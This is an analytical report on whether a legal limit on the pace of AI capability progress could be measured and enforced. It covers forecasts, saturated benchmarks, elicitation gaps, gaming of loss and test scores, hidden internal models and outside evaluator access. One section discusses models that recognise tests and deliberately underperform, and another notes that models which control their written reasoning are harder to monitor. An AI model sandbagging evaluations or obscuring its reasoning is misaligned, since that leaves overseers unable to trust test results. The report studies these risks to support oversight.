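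For agents with simple tools, the error was larger and in the other direction. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% for January 2026, but mini-SWE-agent, an agent program of about 100 lines, had already passed 74% in November. Differences in test conditions can't explain the whole gap. Models had also come to rely much less on elaborate tools, and a trend fitted to earlier models could not capture that change.

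Forecasts of a combined index have done better. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year and projected a frontier score of about 4.4 units by October 2028, or about 192 on the ECI scale. One year of the same trend gives an ECI of about 165.5 for October 2026, or 163 to 168 across their range for the trend. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer in an autumn comparison, has an ECI of 166, which is within that range.

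This impressive result concerns the best model from any company. When one company's model is late or disappointing, another company often releases a strong one, so the best available model improves more steadily than any single company's models do. A rate limit on individual companies would require forecasts of each company's next model, which are harder to make.

The trend can also change. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made with their method in September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date because it was close to the worst case. A forecaster could watch for such changes. In their simulations, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained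 none. With so many false positives, a detected acceleration could justify a closer look at a developer, but not an order to stop a training run.

### Recent surprises

Claude Mythos Preview shows how a model can surprise forecasters in one field. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Under a limit of 12 points a year, seven months of progress is 7 points, more than twice the 3 points per release allowed to a developer releasing a model every three months. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was much larger. Someone who knew the size of the planned training run could have expected a large gain, but not that hacking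 would be one of the fields where it appeared.

Progress has also been slower than expected. OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for years before 2026. Scaling laws estimate what a run of a given size will achieve if it goes well, so someone who assumed in 2023 that OpenAI would keep enlarging its runs successfully would have expected a much lower loss by 2025. Reasoning models sped up progress on mathematics and programming, but forecasters who expected the same everywhere would have been wrong about the WeirdML benchmark, where Epoch AI found no acceleration.

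Nobody, including Pachocki, seems able to say which abilities the next fall in loss will bring. Yudkowsky made this complaint about OpenAI's chart, but the complaint is older than the chart. In the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a commenter asks forecasters who extrapolate loss to say at what level a language model could hack computers. The commenter suggests that loss may fall smoothly because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate S-curves, each for something the model learns fairly suddenly. If so, forecasters could predict the average perfectly and still not know which skill comes next.

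The successful ECI forecast doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection, because it predicted the overall score and not the specific abilities behind it. It does show that a limit on how fast the score rises could be workable without knowing what those abilities will be. But such a limit might not be safe, since a permitted gain of 3 points could include the ability to carry out a dangerous attack.

### Smaller steps and tests during training

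A rule could reduce the need for foresight by requiring smaller steps. This works only if forecasts of small steps are more accurate than forecasts of large ones. If the error stays at 3 points, quarterly releases become impossible, as the table at the start shows. If the error is always 30% of the expected gain, a developer can aim for 67% of any permitted gain, such as 2 points out of 3 or 8 out of 12, with a 5% risk of exceeding the limit. A bad miss does less damage when the step is smaller. One time in a hundred, the developer would exceed the 3-point limit by at least 0.4 points, or the 12-point limit by at least 1.6.

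Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a version of this idea. The company committed to test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) rose fourfold, including during a training run. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability grows with compute implies that a fourfold increase adds about 5.5 ECI points, nearly half of what a limit of 12 points a year would allow. Testing at every doubling would reduce the interval between tests to about 2.8 points.

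Tests during training use checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saves as the run proceeds. Measuring a checkpoint's loss takes little compute, and loss changes slowly late in a run. Under the 2022 formula, training the one-trillion-parameter model on the second half of its data lowers loss by only about 0.017. A developer could therefore stop quite close to a chosen loss. But developers usually make the training adjustments smaller toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss further, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run tests worse than it would if the developer first finished it with these smaller adjustments.

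Measuring abilities takes more work, because a pretrained checkpoint doesn't follow instructions reliably or use tools well. The developer would have to give each checkpoint some RL before testing it, and a short course of RL might not bring out the abilities that the full course would. Tests are easier during the RL stage, when each checkpoint is already a working model. Frequent tests would probably be most useful at that stage too, because that is where forecasts are weakest.

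Pausing training for these tests would delay the model. A 100-day run with ten week-long pauses would take 170 days, although the developer could use the chips for other work during the pauses. Letting training continue during each test would avoid the delay, but the model might pass the limit before the results arrived. Late in pretraining, that risk is small if the limit is on loss, but harder to judge if it is on abilities that appear suddenly.

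Smaller steps also make each gain harder to measure, so the regulator would still have to add up the steps over a year or more. When a developer stops a run early, the unfinished model remains on its computers. A company that abandoned the rule, or a thief who copied the checkpoint and had enough chips, could finish the training without starting again. This is another form of the unused progress that concerns Larsen and colleagues.

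## Whether tests capture what the strongest models can do

Even if the forecast is good, someone has to test the finished model, and the test can make it look weaker than it is. The tasks may be too easy, so that a strong model and a much stronger one get nearly the same score. Or the tester may fail to bring out an ability that the model has, for example by not giving it a tool it needs. Researchers call this missed ability the elicitation gap. Both problems matter most at the frontier, where a limit would apply.

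### How a test runs out

The logistic curve behind ECI shows how quickly a test loses its value as models improve. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of equal difficulty and a slope of 0.1, and a model has a chance p of solving each task. The standard error of its estimated ability, in points, is

SE = 1 ÷ (0.1 × √(100 × p × (1 − p)))

The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The table also shows how much the score rises when the model gains 3 points of ability, which is the quarterly allowance under a limit of 12 points a year.

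| Expected score | Rise in score from a 3-point gain | Standard error of estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 percentage points | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 10.1 |

A tester needs about five times as many tasks to measure capability as precisely at a score of 95% as at 50%, and 25 times as many at 99%. A score of 5% is as uninformative as one of 95%, so very hard tasks are no use until models start to solve some of them. If the frontier gained 13 points a year, its score on this test would rise from 50% to 79% after one year and 93% after two.

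The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same point about METR's time-horizon tasks. The estimate's precision depends largely on tasks that a model solves about half the time, and tasks it almost always solves add very little. As a result, METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

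A test stops distinguishing between strong models even sooner if some of its questions are faulty. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to international law, was a standard benchmark in the early 2020s. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) traces its history in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, and GPT-4 nearly doubled that to 86.4%. Scores then rose only slightly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every sound question correctly gets only about 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

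Faulty questions also shrink the differences between models below that ceiling. Suppose 6.5% of the questions are faulty and two models get all of them wrong, but one answers 94% of the sound questions correctly and the other 98%. Their recorded scores are 87.9% and 91.6%. With a slope of 0.1, the true difference in ability is 11.4 points, but the recorded scores imply only 4.1. A tester who knows how many questions are faulty can correct for this, but near the ceiling the correction must be very accurate. A tester who put the faulty share at 7.5% instead of 6.5% would overestimate the stronger model's ability by nearly 8 points.

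### Why harder tests come slowly

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can estimate it well only if its test set includes tasks the model fails. METR had few such tasks left when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

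METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year's progress under a limit of three doublings a year. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Cotra thinks the estimate may have been too low. Agents had already written web browsers and compilers that would take people weeks or months to write. These programs had flaws, but they were better than one would expect from the agents' measured horizons. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, and by early March considered that forecast much too conservative.

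By June, METR could not set an upper limit on a new model's ability by testing alone. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit. METR still judged, partly from mistakes it had observed and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may be sound, but it is too imprecise for a regulator to tell a gain of 12 points from one of 18.

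The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks. Timothy Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, four attempts, METR's usual number, would cost $32,000, and 20 such tasks would cost $640,000. A regulator or any frontier developer could afford that. Finding the programmers is harder, because each would have to work full-time for four weeks on an artificial project, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Some would fail the task, and METR would have no completion time to record for them.

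*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR could easily add long tasks. METR could add them quickly by using experts' estimates of how long the tasks take instead of timing people, as it already does for 29% of its tasks. But these estimates are a weaker basis for a legal limit, because experts might misjudge month-long projects by more than they misjudge short ones. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened METR's confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. The effect could be larger if most of the times were estimates.

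Recent experience suggests that new tasks also become too easy quickly. Few tasks in METR's enlarged January 2026 set were hard for the latest models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. Each replacement also leaves gaps in the historical record. METR recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed substantially different software to run the tests, and some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

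Comparing AI with people is also getting harder because some programmers don't want to work without AI. In a METR trial of how much AI speeds up programmers, some declined to take part, or left out particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR now considers that method unreliable. Timing people who work without AI may also become unreliable if the best programmers no longer want to work that way.

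### METR's November update

METR's original time horizon series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In an update published on November 20, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that public models' abilities that could speed up AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, by METR's estimate, and that others are open-ended and require judgment. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

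The designs are getting better, though. A year earlier, METR rated models' performance on this task "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Ratings like these put models in order, which is enough for a cap, but they don't show whether moving from one rating to the next is six months' permitted progress or two years'. They also depend on a few expert graders, whose standards may change as they get used to better work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

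A capability index like METR's MCI can reduce the need to time humans on tasks, because researchers can estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it. They could then use a month-long task before anyone had spent a month on it. But if a model solves even the hardest tasks in an index, researchers can't tell from the results whether its ability is slightly or vastly beyond what those tasks require.

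Scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

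Neither finding helps with an upper bound. A model that writes code too untidy for any maintainer to accept can still break into a computer system, where untidiness does no harm. But a model that does well on tasks a program can check may speed up AI research less than its score suggests, so a limit based on such tasks could be stricter than intended.

### What better testing can add

A tester can get more out of the same model by improving its instructions, its tools, its training or its computing time.

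A model's test score used to depend heavily on the instructions it was given. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that telling a GPT-3 model to think step by step raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Developers now train models to reason without being told, so this instruction adds much less.

Tools include the software that lets a model run programs, read files and keep track of a long task. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 models would score 33 percentage points higher with the best tools than with simple ones on SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 points higher on Cybench. They attributed the smaller difference on Cybench to how little effort developers had put into tools for it. If they are right, the difference between scores with simple tools and with the best ones partly reflects how much work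 developers have done on the tools, and it may grow as they do more.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate how such losses could combine on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored with strong settings. Using public comparisons, they estimate that a model keeps 90% of its score without extended reasoning, 69% with weaker tools and 53% with weaker software to organize its work. These figures exaggerate the losses, because the weaker setup in each comparison also used an older model. Even small losses compound, so if a tester falls 5% short in each of nine independent respects, the model keeps only 63% of its score.

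A small amount of further training can bring out abilities that instructions and tools do not. In April 2026 METR trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which a model followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought. On different tasks, the average share of such instructions that the models followed then rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A tester who was not allowed to train the models would have found only about a third of this ability, which matters for safety because a model that controls its written reasoning is harder to monitor.

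More computing time helps a model succeed because it can reason for longer or try again. Suppose a model solves tasks of a certain length 20% of the time, and the tester allows five attempts and can recognize a correct answer. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On the time-horizon curve, with the invented slope of 0.6 used earlier, the rise from 20% to 67% corresponds to 3.5 doublings of task length.

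Nguyen and Fithian found, however, that repeated attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. By their formula, with a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, five attempts raise the chance of success to only 39%, which is equivalent to 1.5 doublings. That is still half of what a limit of three doublings a year would permit, and the tester gains it without changing the model.

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of all these kinds in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability grows with compute, fivefold and twentyfold increases correspond to about 6 and 12 ECI points. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much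 a tester might miss today.

### One model with two readings

A hypothetical model takes a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The tester improves the test conditions in stages, keeping each earlier improvement.

| Test conditions | Score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions, no tools | 27% | 140 |
| With good tools | 38% | 145 |
| With a little further training | 50% | 150 |
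| With ten times the computing time | 62% | 155 |

The estimates differ by 15 points, although the only change to the model itself is a little further training. If the limit were 12 points a year, a regulator could find a breach without any progress by testing last year's model under the conditions in the first row and an equally capable new model under the conditions in the last row. If the conditions were reversed, the tests would show no gain even if the new model were really 15 points better.

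Such a comparison could happen by accident, for example if a developer gave evaluators access to a new model before its tools were ready, or if a tester ran out of money for long attempts. Readers of many published evaluations can't check whether this happened. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full papers they examined on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

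### How much progress comes from spending more

The leading models now often use far more computing time per task than their predecessors, and researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress depends on this extra time. The answer affects forecasts, because computing time per task can't rise forever. It also affects measurement, because a developer could raise a model's score by giving it more time.

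Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the gains from RL came from enabling models to make good use of longer chains of thought. On that view, much of the progress since the first reasoning models requires extra compute each time somebody uses the model. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this view.

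A commenter on the Redwood post suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than their time horizon. Suppose the horizon becomes eight times as long in a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon rises fourfold, each hour of human work that the model replaces costs half as much as before, and developers can easily afford the progress. If it rises sixteenfold, each hour costs twice as much, and developers could not keep this up for many years.

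This check helps determine whether a trend can last, but it doesn't show whether gains come from better models or bigger budgets. Even if the cost per hour is falling, the new model might have a much shorter horizon on the old model's budget. METR researchers drew a related distinction when they explained the mismatch between OpenAI's loss and its index scores, since a model can also get better at using the same number of output tokens.

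A tester has to run both models on several budgets to separate the two effects. Suppose an old model has an ability of 140 on a budget of $1 per task and 149 on $100, and a new model a year later has 150 and 155. The gain is 10 points on the small budget and 6 on the large one, but 15 if the tester gives only the new model the large budget. The new model would therefore exceed a limit of 8 points a year if the rule specified the small budget for both models, but not if it specified the large one.

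A small fixed budget makes tests cheap and comparable, but a thief or a government might spend much more on one important task than any routine test allows. Tests used to enforce a cap on dangerous abilities should therefore have a large budget. For a rate limit, it would be safer to test with both small and large budgets and apply the limit to the larger gain, although this would produce more false alarms.

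### Models that recognize tests

A model can also score below its ability because it doesn't make its best effort. It may recognize that it is being tested and, because of its training, act differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that testers should check whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance.

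In a METR note from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment tests, which check for misbehavior, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. This is evidence that models could behave differently on the two kinds of test, but not that they hold back on capability tests.

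Even a small chance of deliberate underperformance weakens an upper bound on a model's ability. A model that solves a task has shown the ability, but a tester can conclude from a failure that the model lacks it only by assuming that the model tried. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would fail the test 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 9%.

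If such failures were independent accidents, the tester could repeat the test, and after three failures the chance would be about 0.1%. But if the model would deliberately fail every time, the second and third tests add no information, and the chance stays at 9%. More tasks reduce random error but can't remove this doubt. The tester needs a different kind of evidence for that, such as signs of the ability in the model's written reasoning or in ordinary use.

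A rate limit has a further problem if the tendency to hold back on tests changes between models. If a developer's newer models started to hold back, its progress would appear to slow, and the regulator would relax its oversight just as the scores became less trustworthy.

### When a gap leaves the rate unharmed

Defenders of testing can reply that a constant gap, like any other error that all the scores share, cancels out of a rate. Only a change in the gap distorts it:

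measured pace = true pace − yearly growth of the gap

Suppose true ability rises by 12 points in a year, and test scores start out 10 points below it. The measured gain is 18 points if that gap shrinks to 4 points, but only 6 if it grows to 16.

The strongest argument for a fixed testing protocol is that results depend on the conventions used. METR (2026) estimates that different reasonable conventions for timing people could change a model's time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and says consistency mattered most. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends using the same prompting techniques for all the models in a comparison.

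But it isn't obvious what should stay the same. Testers can give every model identical tools, instructions and budgets. This is easy to check, but it disadvantages models trained to work with different tools. Or testers can put the same effort into getting each model to perform its best. METR does something close to this. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose each model's tools, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, looks for cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes one to two weeks. This approach is fairer to unusual models, but it makes the result depend on the testers' skill, which may improve over time.

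Testing under fixed conditions doesn't guarantee a constant gap between measured performance and the best achievable performance either. On SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, the best agents scored only about six points higher than one with very simple tools. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a 33-point gap for January. The gap was smaller because models had come to rely less on elaborate tools. A tester who used only simple tools throughout would have counted that change as part of the models' progress and overestimated how fast the best agents were improving.

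*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the opposite complaint about METR, arguing that much of the progress in 2025 came from the tools around the models, which METR's tests missed. Both complaints can be true of different tools. Simple tools caught up on well-defined bug fixes, while tools for longer projects may have pulled ahead.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models tested in 12,668 academic papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. The gap comes mostly from researchers testing old or cheap models, but a growing gap from any cause makes progress look slower than it is. If the frontier rose by 13 points a year, the models in these papers would rise by only about 9, and a regulator who relied on the papers would conclude that progress was within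 a limit of 12. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, since the median was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with an ECI score.

The gap between tests and real work can also change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Naam, the ratio for OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. If that continues, a rule that limits growth in test scores will hold the growth of real usefulness below the rate it sets. The comparison is loose because the extrapolated and reported horizons are based on different kinds of tasks.

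A regulator could also allow for the gap with a published margin. Under a cap at 160, for instance, a model might have to score below 150, leaving 10 points for improvements found after its release. This is sensible for a cap if the margin is large enough. If Davidson's survey is still any guide, the margin should be between 6 and 12 points, which is half a year's to a full year's allowance under a limit of 12 points a year. The same margin doesn't help with a rate limit, because subtracting 10 points from every score leaves the differences unchanged. Nobody can calculate a margin for a model that deliberately underperforms, because the shortfall depends on how much ability the model is hiding.

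For a rate limit, the better remedy is to retest the old model whenever the test conditions improve. If better tools raise the old model's score from 140 to 146 and the new model scores 155, the regulator can attribute 9 points to the new model and 6 to the tools. Developers would have to keep old models available, which they often don't do now. The comparison would still miss any gain in the new model that existing tools don't bring out.

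## Whether outsiders can check the number

Only the developer can supply an old model for retesting, or the tools and settings a new model needs to perform at its best. Under a rate limit, the developer would lose money if the new model scored too high.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A hospital judged by how long patients wait in its emergency department can cut the recorded wait by leaving them in ambulances outside. A shorter recorded wait usually meant faster care before anyone set the target, but the target gave managers a reason to look for changes that affected only the record.

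### How a developer could distort each measure

The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, called perplexity "very Goodhartable". He wrote that a developer could surely make it worse while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. A calculation supports his claim. Suppose a developer adds a token that never occurs in real text and makes the model give it 5% of the probability at every position. Every correct token then gets 95% of its former probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or 0.051. That would hide a year's progress under a limit of 0.05 a year, and the developer could restore the model by deleting the token.

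Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. If a short run on ordinary text lowered the loss from 0.750 to 0.745, the first reading was probably honest. If it lowered the loss to 0.690, the developer had probably hidden something. (These figures are invented.)

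Auditors would have more trouble with changes a developer might make for good reasons. According to oaoage, Kaplan lists the format of the test text as a weakness. For example, a model trained on code files that start with the file's name may predict worse if the tester leaves the names out. Larsen and his co-authors also list training data that worsens the loss in a way further training does not easily undo, and odd changes to the tokenizer. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

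Davidmanheim replied to Stein-Perlman that pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular dataset. The two mostly agree about deliberate cheating, and both give a regulator reason to keep the test text secret. Larsen and his co-authors are probably right that people would notice gross distortion, but small distortions can also undermine a rate limit. A developer that hid a fall of 0.01 in loss could exceed a limit of 0.05 a year by a fifth.

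Developers can train for test scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on AECI. Under a rate limit, a developer would gain most by inflating its score just before the limit began. If tuning raised the starting score by 3 points and the developer then stopped tuning, a true gain of 15 points in the first year would appear as 12. The developer could also lower measured scores by giving testers poor tools, and a model might deliberately underperform without the developer's knowledge.

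Compute is easier to count, but someone has to label what it is used for. Dean and Larsen warn that the labels can drift without anyone lying, especially if a company moves research to outside computers or classes capability work as something else. This can happen if each team simply settles doubtful cases in its own favor. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up progress. They point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they propose a narrower one so that companies can still use the rest of their compute for safety and for customers.

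### Models the public never sees

Even undistorted public scores cover only released models. Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 scored 6.9 AECI points above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. That gap equals about seven months of progress under a limit of 12 points a year, or about three months at the pace METR recently measured at Anthropic.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not affect the measured growth rate, just as a constant elicitation gap does not, but a growing delay makes growth look slower than it is. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points in a year, while its public models fall from two months behind to five months behind. The public models improve by only 9 points, which is nine months of progress. A limit that applied only to released models would encourage longer delays, because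 a company could keep its strongest model for research and stay within the limit.

Unreleased models have already affected estimates of the pace. Adding Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), writes that the internal models rule out the account that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. One can argue for that account from the public models alone. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies can run their models with vastly more compute than their customers can.

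An evaluator inside an AI company can test the models it is given, but those tests do not prove that the company has no stronger model. To rule out a stronger model, an auditor has to account for every large training run. A limit on capability therefore needs much of the same compute logging as a limit on compute.

### What access evaluators have

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access like that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and have them monitor the figures it publishes on research, oversight and compute.

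OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. The table compares two of these assessments with the one METR completed at Anthropic in October.

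| Assessment | Subject | Length | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | 6 weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned and under control | 4 months | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

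Of these three, only METR's assessment concerned the pace of progress. OpenAI describes its program as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so even full access on those terms would not let outsiders calculate a growth rate. A rate limit has to cover internal models, so Transluce's terms would keep the most important measurements from the public.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the other terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

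*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to examine OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use. By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from establishing whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo's right to describe the conditions it works under is valuable because, without it, the public might take an inconclusive result as reassuring.

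### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of November 5, 2026, is the closest anyone outside a company has come to checking a rate of progress. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

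METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
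| AECI scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation is the opposite of the suspicion that Anthropic tunes its models to its own tests. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

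The main estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, and its staff disagreed on some points.

Readers can check little of this themselves. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could say which findings depended on redacted material, but some of that material was hard to describe without revealing it. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI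 is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

### A limit of two in practice

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold based on a rate. As Cotra describes it, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. Capability must be growing twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. Crossing this threshold is a reason for concern and does not stop development, but the threshold has the same measurement problem as a rate limit.

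In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

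METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either view.

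Anthropic's public statement may have matched its best estimate, but by leaving out the uncertainty, it gave the impression that the company was clearly below two. A rule for reporting a rate should require the range as well as the central figure, and should state in advance whether the limit applies to the central figure or to one end of the range. At 1.9, Anthropic would have been within the limit if a breach required the whole range to be above two, but in breach if compliance required the whole range to be below two.

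METR has also found plain mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report and judged that its evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. An outside reader of the February report could not have found the missing answer.

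A rate limit could require less disclosure than METR's full assessment did. To calculate the pace of progress, the public needs the score, date, test conditions and error range of each important internal model, but not the reasons for the progress. METR published AECI scores for several unnamed internal models, so Anthropic evidently considered those safe to release. Those scores were enough for dprkay to redraw the trend and challenge METR's presentation of it. A law could bar companies from redacting such figures.

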